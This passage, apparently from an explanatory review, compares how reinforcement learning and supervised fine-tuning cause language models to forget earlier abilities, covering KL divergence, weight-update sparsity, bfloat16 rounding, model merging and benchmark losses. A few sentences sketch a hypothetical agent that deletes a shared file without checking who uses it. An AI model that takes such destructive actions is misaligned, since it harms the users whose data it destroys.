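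KL and forgetting might rise together only because both grow during training, so the researchers also varied the KL directly. For each image, they calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the base network's, which is the base network's own probabilities for the correct labels, rescaled to sum to one. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused even less forgetting than RL, while SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as much as RL. Forgetting in this task therefore depended on the network's final distribution, and the algorithm mattered only because it affected that distribution.

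### The part played by the model's own samples

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions to find out whether RL causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own samples or because it lowers the probability of bad ones.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
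| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. Its 1–0 version gives correct samples a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just produced. SimPO trains a model to prefer a supplied correct answer to a supplied incorrect one. In the experiment, 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. Training on the model's own samples kept KL divergence and forgetting low, with or without negative examples.

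The three-answer example shows why such samples limit the change. Suppose the base model produces many answers and training keeps only the correct ones. A and B survive in their original ratio of 3 to 1, so the reweighted distribution gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. Both probabilities have grown by a factor of 2.5, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\Vert\,\text{base}) = 0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.30} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.10} = \ln\frac{1}{0.4} = 0.92$$

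SFT on examples of answer B alone would instead push the probability of B towards 1, and the KL divergence from the starting model towards ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both models solve the task every time, but the SFT model has moved much further from the starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma that no other always-correct distribution is as close to the base model as the reweighted one. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $p(S)$ their total probability under the base model. For any distribution $q$ that produces only correct answers,

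$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) + \ln\frac{1}{p(S)}$$

where $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the base distribution rescaled over the correct answers. The logarithm is the same for every $q$, so the total is smallest when $q$ equals the rescaled distribution and the KL term on the right is zero. For a model that always gives answer B, that term is ln 4, or 1.386. Adding 0.916 gives the 2.30 above.

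Their theorem extends the lemma from one round of reweighting to a whole training run. It treats each round as two steps. Reweighting finds the always-correct distribution closest to the current policy, and imitation then finds the policy closest to that distribution among those the network can represent. Repeating these steps leads to the policy with the smallest KL(new‖base) among the always-correct policies the network can represent.

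### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires a finite set of outputs, a reward of 0 or 1, and a whole output chosen in a single decision. The imitation steps must be exact, or have errors that add up to a finite total. The policies that the network can represent must form an exponential family, which roughly means that log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from normalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet this condition. They also assume that every policy in the family gives every output some probability, and that at least one policy in the family is always correct. These two assumptions cannot both hold exactly if any output is wrong, because every policy would then have some chance of producing it. The theorem is therefore best read as describing a limit.

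Real training also differs from the theorem by taking a small gradient step in place of each complete imitation step. Suppose the model computes its probabilities from one adjustable score per answer. The policy gradient raises each correct answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability, so A's lead over B grows. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has 95% and B has 4%, and the ratio of A to B has risen from 3:1 to about 24:1. KL(new‖base) is then 1.02, compared with 0.86 for exact reweighting at the same accuracy and 2.23 for a model that gives B the remaining 99%. Policy-gradient training stays fairly close to the base model in this example but does not find the closest solution.

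Reinforcement learning also strengthens whichever solution the base model was already more likely to produce, so staying close to the base model preserves its tendencies, including harmful ones. In this example, the more likely solution leaves the shared file intact. If the starting probabilities of A and B were swapped, the same reward would train the model to delete the file.

Another gap is that the theorem concerns KL(new‖base), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖new). This hardly matters in ParityMNIST, where both predicted forgetting well. For a single prompt, the same split between correct answers also minimises both. If C must end at 1%, for example, that split is 3 to 1 between A and B. But KL(base‖new) keeps growing as C disappears, so it partly measures how thoroughly the model has stopped making its old mistakes. A proof that one divergence is small does not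 limit the other. The theorem also covers only the new task, where it gives a reason for RL to stay close to the base model. The evidence connecting that closeness to older abilities comes from the experiments.

### Other explanations

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, on MMLU, or on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, along with mathematics and two safety tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains on the trained task and the average losses on the others, in percentage points, were as follows.

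| Trained task | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. Chen and colleagues also conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less. Their GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

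Lai and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. According to Chen and colleagues, Lai and colleagues attribute the effect to a particular way of estimating the advantage, which implicitly restrains the updates. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the explanation as learning from negative examples. The two descriptions are compatible, because subtracting the group's average reward makes a failed answer count as a negative example. Chen and colleagues tested the idea with REINFORCE, which uses the plain reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is almost the same test as 1–0 REINFORCE in *RL's Razor*, and both groups found little forgetting without an advantage estimate. The estimate may still help a little. When trained on instruction following, models lost 3.4 points on the other tasks with GRPO and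 7.7 with REINFORCE, even though GRPO gained slightly more on the trained task.

A version of SFT that Chen and colleagues call Self-SFT is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. By the lemma, such answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the base model, yet the forgetting was severe. After Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after imitating a model with 70 billion parameters. A likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample teaches the model those particular answers and not the distribution they came from. The model's KL(base‖new) was 39.3 after Self-SFT, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. When Chen and colleagues drew fresh samples from the partly trained model at the start of each epoch,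 SFT reached the same accuracy as before with little or no forgetting.

Across their models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL(base‖new) and forgetting was only 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on MMLU with Self-SFT had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points elsewhere. With SFT on the larger model's answers, its divergence was three times as high, but it lost only 11.9 points. The correlation is weak partly because it combines tasks with very different scales of divergence, since Countdown produced values more than ten times those for MMLU. GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting for every model and task that they tabulated. In these experiments, KL therefore reliably separates RL from SFT, but it does not rank the versions of SFT by forgetting.

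The training data also mattered in a task that was new to the model. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes training Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models for images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles, which were absent from existing pretraining collections. SFT taught the puzzles quickly but caused catastrophic forgetting, while RL was slower and preserved earlier knowledge. The answers that RL reinforced interfered less with that knowledge, according to an analysis of each training example's effect, and the base model already assigned them fairly high probability. SFT on simulated RL answers was also quick, and it preserved more knowledge than ordinary SFT. This matches the ParityMNIST result for SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs.

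KL divergence predicted forgetting even less well in Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. The paper compares supervised ways of teaching a finished model the contents of new documents, and does not study RL. For two models, it correlates KL divergence on the training documents with losses in instruction following and mathematics. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 for synthetic news. For biomedical texts, one was 0.39 and the other three were between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation is based on only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level. The results are therefore weak evidence against a link between KL and forgetting, and they do not settle whether the link holds in RL.

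A more basic limit is that each training run has only one KL value on the new task, so that value cannot predict which older abilities will suffer. In their benchmark results, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B on the news texts cut its mathematics score from 50% to 24%, but its score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell only from 54% to 52%.

### Old and new behaviour as a mixture

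SFT and RL can also be described as matching the model to a target distribution. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), where the target is the distribution the example answers come from. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(model‖target), where the target is the base distribution reweighted towards high rewards. Papers often call these forward and reverse KL, although *RL's Razor* uses the same names for KL divergences between the fine-tuned and base models.

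Chen and colleagues used bell curves to stand for old and new behaviour, and found that whether RL or SFT forgot more depended on how many peaks the model had. A model with a single peak had to abandon one behaviour to learn the other, and RL lost slightly more of the old behaviour, with its overlap falling by 0.70 compared with 0.64 for SFT. The two objectives suggest this result, because KL(target‖model) is large if the model misses anything that the target contains, whereas KL(model‖target) can be fairly small for a model that covers only part of the target. When the model had a separate peak for each behaviour, SFT reduced the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12, while RL moved the new peak and left the old one largely in place, although RL also forgot when the new target was far enough away.

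*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) formalizes this picture. It represents the model as a mixture, with weight $\beta$ on an old component and $1-\beta$ on a new one. Forgetting can mean that $\beta$ falls to zero, or that the old component drifts from its correct shape. If $\beta$ falls to zero but the old component is unchanged, the model still stores the old behaviour perfectly but never produces it, so the knowledge is closer to being hard to reach than to being erased.

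If the components do not overlap, SFT on new data alone minimises $\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the model's weight on the old behaviour, plus a term for how well the new component fits. The logarithm is 1.39 at $\beta = 0.75$ and zero at $\beta = 0$, so training pushes $\beta$ towards zero however well the model had learned the old behaviour. Mixing old examples into the training data prevents this, and $\beta$ then settles at their share of the data. The RL objective is lowest when $\beta$ equals the weight of the old behaviour in the target. For bell curves of equal width, the pressure on a correct old component has an upper bound that shrinks roughly as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the components in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

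The favourable result for RL relies on a target that already includes the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan illustrate it with a reward designed so that the best policy keeps the desired share. A narrow reward offers no such assurance. For RL with a KL penalty and components that do not overlap, the best weight for the old behaviour is

$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta_0\, e^{r_o/\tau}}{\beta_0\, e^{r_o/\tau} + (1-\beta_0)\, e^{r_n/\tau}}$$

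where $\beta_0$ is its weight in the reference model, $r_o$ and $r_n$ are the rewards for old and new behaviour, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. If the rewards are equal, $\beta^*$ equals $\beta_0$ and the old behaviour keeps its place. If the new behaviour earns 1 and the old one 0, a starting weight of 0.75 falls to 0.52 when $\tau$ is 1, and to about 0.0001 when $\tau$ is 0.1. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find a related effect for TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on one hard problem while trying to solve it. When the components overlap and the new one earns more, the old weight goes all the way to zero unless the KL penalty exceeds a certain threshold.

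This agrees with the two-weight network, in which a reward that did not depend on a feature left it alone and a reward that disfavoured it could suppress it. Sampling from the current model does not remove that pressure, and can add to it by chance because rare behaviours often go unsampled. A behaviour with a probability of 1% is missing from 53% of batches of 64 answers, and an update on such a batch has no example of it to reinforce. The theory also leaves out separate prompts, so old and new behaviour compete directly for probability. Knowledge about shared folders, however, would mostly affect answers to prompts outside the new task, where the competition comes only from shared weights.

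### What closeness on the new task leaves open

A KL divergence measured on coding prompts sets no limit on how far the models' outputs can differ on other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues found a regular relationship between the shift on the new task and the loss of earlier knowledge, but they acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift is more disruptive. In ParityMNIST, the training steps that changed the outputs for digits most also tended to point in the direction that increases errors on clothing. This describes how the damage accumulates in a small network, but it does not show that the same must happen in a language model. In the Self-SFT run, a modest divergence of 3.0 accompanied considerable forgetting, with a 14-point loss.

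Models with similar outputs can have different representations, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the representations. They passed random Wikipedia paragraphs through the base model and through RL and SFT models of similar accuracy on the new task. They measured how well each fine-tuned model's activations preserved the base model's relations between neighbouring paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. Because Wikipedia covers far more than the training task did, this is good evidence that RL left the general organisation of the representations intact.

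The score is weaker evidence about any particular piece of knowledge because it reflects broad similarities between paragraphs. The model could lose the distinction between shared and private folders without much change in which paragraphs lie near each other.

Averaging KL over the new task can also hide a change in behaviour, even when the relevant decision occurs within the task. Suppose that, before deleting a file, the base model checks who uses it 90% of the time and the trained model does so 10% of the time. For that decision, KL(base‖new) is 1.76. If the decision arises in one prompt out of a hundred and nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is 0.018. The smallest value that Chen and colleagues list for a GRPO run is 0.4, more than twenty times as large, so by this measure the trained model would count as exceptionally close to its starting point even though it now rarely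 checks before deleting files.

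## How many weights change, and what that shows

Another way to measure how much RL changes a model is to compare its weights before and after training. Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that training leaves unchanged, and it is well above half for many RL-trained models. This suggests that most of the model's earlier knowledge is intact, but the inference depends on what an unchanged weight means.

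### The first counts

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints of ten models from before and after RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights unchanged, so they concluded that it updates only about 5% to 30% of a model. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoints, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. Several of the seven algorithms, including DPO, learn from fixed collections of better and worse answers and are RL only in a loose sense. But the on-policy methods gave similar results, with 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

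The changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix has changed, so Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the few changed weights span almost everything the matrices can represent. However, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows that pure noise also reaches 99.6% of full rank on a similar count. The fine-tuning updates in that study had a stable rank, which gives more weight to the strongest directions, 78% to 94% lower than that of noise. A nearly full rank therefore does not show that an update is spread evenly over its directions. The study's updates came mostly from SFT and further training on text, so RL updates may differ.

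Mukherjee and colleagues also trained the starting model again, updating only the weights that had changed in the full run. The retrained model matched the fully trained one in 94% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, an on-policy method. The retrained PRIME model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% after full training.

This procedure needs a complete training run to identify the weights. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose them before training by measuring how much each weight affected the model's own answers to the training prompts. In a small Qwen3 model, training the most influential 0.1% of weights gave 85% of the improvement from training all the weights, and training 5% gave 99%. A small part of the network is therefore enough to learn the task, although an ordinary run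 changes far more of it.

### Correcting for the number format

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance strongly affects the results for some models. Tightening it to 0.00000001 lowered the share of weights counted as unchanged in one PPO model from 80.8% to 52.5%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Path Not Taken* why no fixed tolerance works well. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The fixed test counts a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged, although bfloat16 stores the two values differently. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a tolerance proportional to the weight, small enough that two weights count as equal only if their stored values are identical. By this test, 36% to 92% of weights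 were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

RL and SFT still differ after the correction, but many RL updates are less sparse than the first counts suggested. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models, so the results can be compared directly.

| RL-trained model | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, identical stored values |
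|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Wu and colleagues also list an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 46.5% unchanged, so RL does not always change fewer weights than SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw the sparsity vanish in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing between values. The models performed identically in float32, so RL's gains do not depend on leaving most weights unchanged.

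### How rounding hides an update

For *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics. At each training step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

The explanation lies in the spacing of bfloat16 numbers. The format has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. By Miahi and Belilovsky's rule of thumb, an update must be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is

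$$\frac{0.02}{256} \approx 0.000078$$

Near 0.02, stored values are 0.000122 apart, and a weight that starts on one of them must move half that distance before it rounds to the next. Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.000003, at each step, so the stored value changes only after about 20 steps in the same direction.

The first 20 steps still contribute to training, because standard training also keeps a float32 copy of each weight. The optimiser adds every update to this copy, and the model computes with a version rounded to bfloat16. Small updates therefore accumulate in the float32 copy until they are large enough to change the rounded value. If developers train directly in bfloat16, rounding discards the small updates. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that such training needs larger learning rates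 to compensate.

Other papers report similar measurements. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that three RL algorithms each changed about 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights per step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes float32 updates that are nonzero for nearly every weight but leave about 99% of the bfloat16 values unchanged.

The figure for a single step is a poor guide to a whole run. By the earlier estimate, a weight that doesn't affect the reward drifts by about 0.00016 over 3,000 steps. For a weight of 0.02, that is more than twice the distance needed to change its stored value. About 70% of such weights would end the run with a new value, so a change in a weight doesn't show that the task required it.

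This calculation suggests that the share of unchanged weights should fall as training lengthens, and Wu and colleagues found that it did in PPO runs on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Accuracy in those runs fluctuated while the number of changed weights grew. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a similar decline in a PRIME run, but it levelled off at about 80% unchanged. Zhu and colleagues measured one model with more than 3,000 steps of RL and found only 38% of its weights unchanged. Training length is not the only factor, since 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

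The learning rate and the optimiser also affect how many weights change. RL usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT to remain stable, which is probably part of why it changes fewer weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. Changing the optimiser can increase sparsity. Plain gradient descent lacks Adam's rescaling, so weights with small gradients barely move. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that RL with plain gradient descent changed only 0.02% to 0.46% of weights and performed at least as well as RL with Adam.

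### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the sparsity visible but argue that it does not explain which weights change. In their theory, three "gates" shape an update: a limit on its size, the structure of the pretrained weights, and rounding.

The limit on size comes from on-policy training, which changes the output distribution only a little at each step. If the KL divergence between the new and old policies is at most $K$, then for small steps the change in the weights $\Delta$ satisfies approximately

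$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, taking the least sensitive direction in which the step can move. If the outputs are very sensitive, a small KL divergence permits only a small change in the weights. If they are insensitive, the weights can move much further.

The structure of the pretrained weights then affects where the change goes. Each weight matrix combines a set of independent directions, and a number called a singular value gives the strength of each. Directions with large singular values are called principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that changes along these directions tend to disturb the outputs most, so RL mostly changes the matrix elsewhere. Standard results also limit how much a small update can disturb the principal directions:

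$$|\sigma_k' - \sigma_k| \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert, \qquad \sin\theta_k \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_k'$ are the $k$-th largest singular value before and after the update, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the update's largest singular value, and $\theta_k$ is the largest angle by which the space of the top $k$ directions turns. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 4 and 0.05, and $\lVert \Delta W \rVert = 0.05$. The largest singular value can then change by at most 0.5%, and its direction can turn by at most about half a degree. These limits follow only from the update being small, so experiments are needed to show whether RL avoids the principal directions.

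Rounding finally hides the smallest changes, especially in large weights, and makes the remaining pattern look sparse.

### Evidence for the theory

Zhu and colleagues tested whether RL favours particular weights by comparing five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that both runs had changed by the number that at least one had changed. For one attention matrix, the average was 0.58, compared with the 0.43 expected if the runs had changed weights independently of each other.

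This overlap is modestly above chance. If each run changes 60% of the weights, chance alone gives a ratio of 0.43, with 36% of the weights changed in both runs. A ratio of 0.58 corresponds to 44% changed in both. The measurements come from a single block of one small model. Part of the overlap may come from rounding, because the stored values of small weights change more easily in every run. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than chance would predict.

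They also scrambled some layers of a Qwen3 model by rotating or reordering the weights without changing the model's outputs. After RL, the overlap between the locations of the changes and those in an unscrambled run fell to chance in the scrambled layers but stayed high in the others. This shows that the locations depend on how the weights are arranged. The experiment does not separate the effect of the principal directions from that of rounding, because a rotation also changes which individual weights are small.

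Comparing singular values is more informative because it does not depend on counting changed weights. In models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, RL left the singular values almost the same and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The RL and SFT versions of the 14-billion-parameter model performed similarly on mathematics, so the difference is not simply that the SFT version had learned the task better. Zhu and colleagues found the same stability after RL in agents trained for web research, software engineering and other multi-step tasks.

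### What happens when RL-trained models are merged

Merging combines models by arithmetic on their weights, most simply by averaging them. Wu and colleagues found that several pairs of RL-trained 7-billion-parameter models merged poorly, although one might expect them to merge well if RL made only a few harmless edits. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems for one RL pair and one SFT pair.

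| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model for all four | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| RL model A | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| RL model B | 90.8% | 80.1% |
| Average of A and B | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| SFT model C | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| SFT model D | 86.2% | 45.5% |
| Average of C and D | 94.2% | 71.9% |

Averaging the two RL models produced a model worse than their shared starting model. Averaging the SFT models produced one that beat both of them on GSM8K. On MATH, averaging the SFT models mainly undid the damage in model D, so that result is weaker evidence that SFT models combine well.

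Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to RL runs finding separate "shortcuts" through the space of possible weights. The updates of two RL runs were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, so knowing the direction of one would barely help predict the other's. This is compatible with the overlap Zhu and colleagues found, since two runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated directions. But random updates to millions of weights would also be nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is not evidence of distinct shortcuts.

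The merged models show that a small update can still do harm. Averaging two perpendicular updates of the same length gives an update only 71% as long as either one, so the merged model is closer to the starting model than its parents are. Wu and colleagues also merged a mathematics model with a coding model. The parents solved 32.9% and 36.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, but the merged model solved only 15.2%, even though the two updates changed just 1.9% of the weights in opposite directions. These results come from averaging, so they do not show that RL itself erodes abilities, but they do show that staying close to the starting weights does not guarantee that abilities survive.

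### From unchanged weights to intact knowledge

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve earlier abilities because it updates fewer weights. This is possible, but even when 80% of the weights are unchanged, an 8-billion-parameter model has 1.6 billion changed ones. Knowledge also depends on combinations of many weights, and a later layer with unchanged weights can compute something different if its input activations have changed. Consistent with this, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting only weakly.

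A small edit can also redirect behaviour. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model's existing weight matrices, for a Qwen2.5 model. The adapter had 13 trainable numbers (26 bytes), yet the model reached 91% on GSM8K. If training so few numbers can bring out a skill, a similarly small change could plausibly stop an agent from checking who uses a file before deleting it. The agent could still retain its knowledge about shared files, just as the two-weight network retained its knowledge when training shrank the readout to zero.

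Hidden updates also complicate counts made during training, because a weight counted as unchanged may be close to changing. After 19 steps in one direction, for example, the weight of 0.02 still has its original stored value, but one or two more steps will change it. The hidden part no longer matters in a finished bfloat16 model, which computes only with the rounded values.

There is a better reason to expect some protection for unrewarded knowledge. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected gradient $g_i$ on a weight satisfies

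$$|g_i| \le s\sqrt{F_i}$$

where, for RL, $s$ measures how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt, and $F_i$ measures how sensitive the model's answers to the training prompts are to that weight. If a weight matters only for knowledge that those prompts never call on, $F_i$ is zero and the reward does not move the weight. The protection is incomplete when the knowledge shares weights with the trained task. Adam weakens it further by enlarging the steps for weights with small gradients.

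The stable singular values show that RL did not reorganise the strongest directions of the weight matrices. This is evidence against widespread damage, and it agrees with the high similarity that Shenfeld and colleagues found between representations before and after RL. It does not establish that knowledge is intact, because stable singular values are much weaker evidence about weak directions. Suppose that in the matrix with singular values of 10, 4 and 0.05, the weakest direction separates shared folders from private ones. An update of size 0.05 could erase that direction and leave the other two unchanged. The OLMo 2 experiment described earlier suggests that weak directions can matter in practice, at least in activations.

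## Abilities that drop after reinforcement learning

A model's average benchmark score can rise while some of its abilities get worse. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the reasoning model QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B with extensive use of reinforcement learning. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared the two models on multiple-choice benchmarks in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They estimated that the share of questions whose answer the model knew rose from 72.3% to 78.6% overall, but fell from 78.9% to 59.8% on questions about sports and films.

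### Counting changed answers

Harmon and colleagues compared answers from before and after training question by question, because a model can forget facts without its total score changing. They counted a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as a gain. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both times may have kept the same 70 correct answers, or it may have lost ten and gained ten others. In the second case it has still lost knowledge, since a newly learned fact about disk formats does not replace a lost one about shared files.

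Guessing complicates the count. With four choices, a random guess is wrong three times out of four, so every three wrong answers suggest one lucky right answer. A score of 70% leaves 30% wrong, which implies that another 10% were lucky guesses and that the model knew 60%. For accuracy $a$ and $k$ choices,

$$\text{share known} = \frac{ka-1}{k-1} = \frac{4\times 0.7-1}{3} = 0.6$$

A lucky guess can also become a wrong answer without any change in knowledge. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it. In the example this gives 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If 10% of answers went from right to wrong, they would subtract that 3% and count the remaining 7% as forgetting.

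The correction is too small if the model makes new guesses on the same questions after training. A model that kept its 60 known answers and guessed at the other 40 would guess about 10 correctly before training and get three quarters of those wrong afterwards. The correction removes only 3 of these 7.5 apparent losses. Real models often repeat their guesses, which reduces the error.

The table shows the corrected results for three models whose training included RL, as percentages of all questions in each category. It compares each model with the one it was trained from.

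| Category | QwQ-32B: lost / gained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct: lost / gained | INTELLECT-2: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 3.2 / 8.9 | 26.0 / 6.0 | 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Culture | 15.7 / 2.9 | 27.0 / 3.4 | 0.7 / 1.1 |
| Logic | 2.8 / 11.8 | 16.8 / 8.4 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| Knowledge | 13.2 / 9.0 | 25.4 / 4.1 | 2.5 / 3.4 |
| Language | 7.9 / 9.7 | 18.2 / 9.6 | 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Liberal arts | 3.1 / 6.3 | 23.7 / 5.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
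| Mathematics | 1.5 / 22.5 | 13.1 / 15.1 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Science and technology | 2.2 / 13.8 | 17.1 / 7.2 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| All | 5.4 / 10.3 | 21.4 / 6.7 | 1.3 / 1.4 |

INTELLECT-2 was made by further training QwQ-32B with RL. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training left the model largely unchanged, so the figures for INTELLECT-2 roughly show how many answers change by chance even after the correction.

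QwQ-32B's losses in culture and knowledge are well above that level, but RL may not be the cause. The same base model lost 15.2% in culture and 15.3% in knowledge after ordinary instruction tuning, and 18.8% and 15.3% after training only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The categories are also narrower than their names suggest. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects.

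The tests that measure knowledge of consequences are mostly in the common sense and language categories. Common sense includes PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. Language includes HellaSwag, as well as Social IQa, which covers how people react to events. QwQ-32B gained more correct answers than it lost in both categories, although the 7.9% it lost in language is not negligible.

### Wrong answers and wrong formats

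Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training included GRPO, appears to have lost over 40% of its starting model's knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and attributed most of this apparent loss to poor adherence to the prompt. The model sometimes produced random text in several languages.

Models trained for programming without RL had similar problems. Some gave the number in an answer option when the test required the option's letter, or put the answer inside Python code. One group of coding models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included worked examples.

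A difference in prompts also affects the comparison for QwQ-32B. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples showing the answer format, but gave the trained models only instructions. If a trained model no longer gives an answer that its base model gave, the cause could therefore be the new prompt, a formatting habit or a real loss of knowledge. Telling these apart requires testing whether the trained model can still produce the answer under other conditions.

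### Five new tasks in sequence

Controlled RL runs have produced clearer losses. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated how much RL causes models to forget. Some used datasets released years before the model, which may have been in the pretraining data, and others drew conclusions from a single narrow task.

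Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on five visual reasoning datasets released in 2025, updating all the weights. The tasks, in order, were interpreting medical images, tracing the shortest route through a picture, solving geometry problems, assembling visual puzzles and reading financial charts. They trained the models for 300 steps on the first task and 600 on each of the others, or 400 for the largest model.

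Route-finding declined the most. The 4-billion-parameter model found 20.8% of the routes before any training and 46.1% after GRPO training on the task. After training on the next task, geometry, it found only 11.0%, about half its original level. Accuracy on medical images fell more gradually, from 71.0% just after training on that task to 60.6% at the end, and stayed above its starting level of 48.7%.

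The scoring exaggerates the change in route-finding skill, because one wrong step makes the whole route wrong. For a ten-step route, a drop in accuracy per step from about 93% to 80% is enough to lower the score from 46% to 11%. The agent would still fail far more often.

The model's earlier abilities also declined. Luo and colleagues tested each model on eleven outside benchmarks after it completed all five tasks, and the table gives the average scores. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers rather than individual tokens.

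| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 50.1 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 35.0 |
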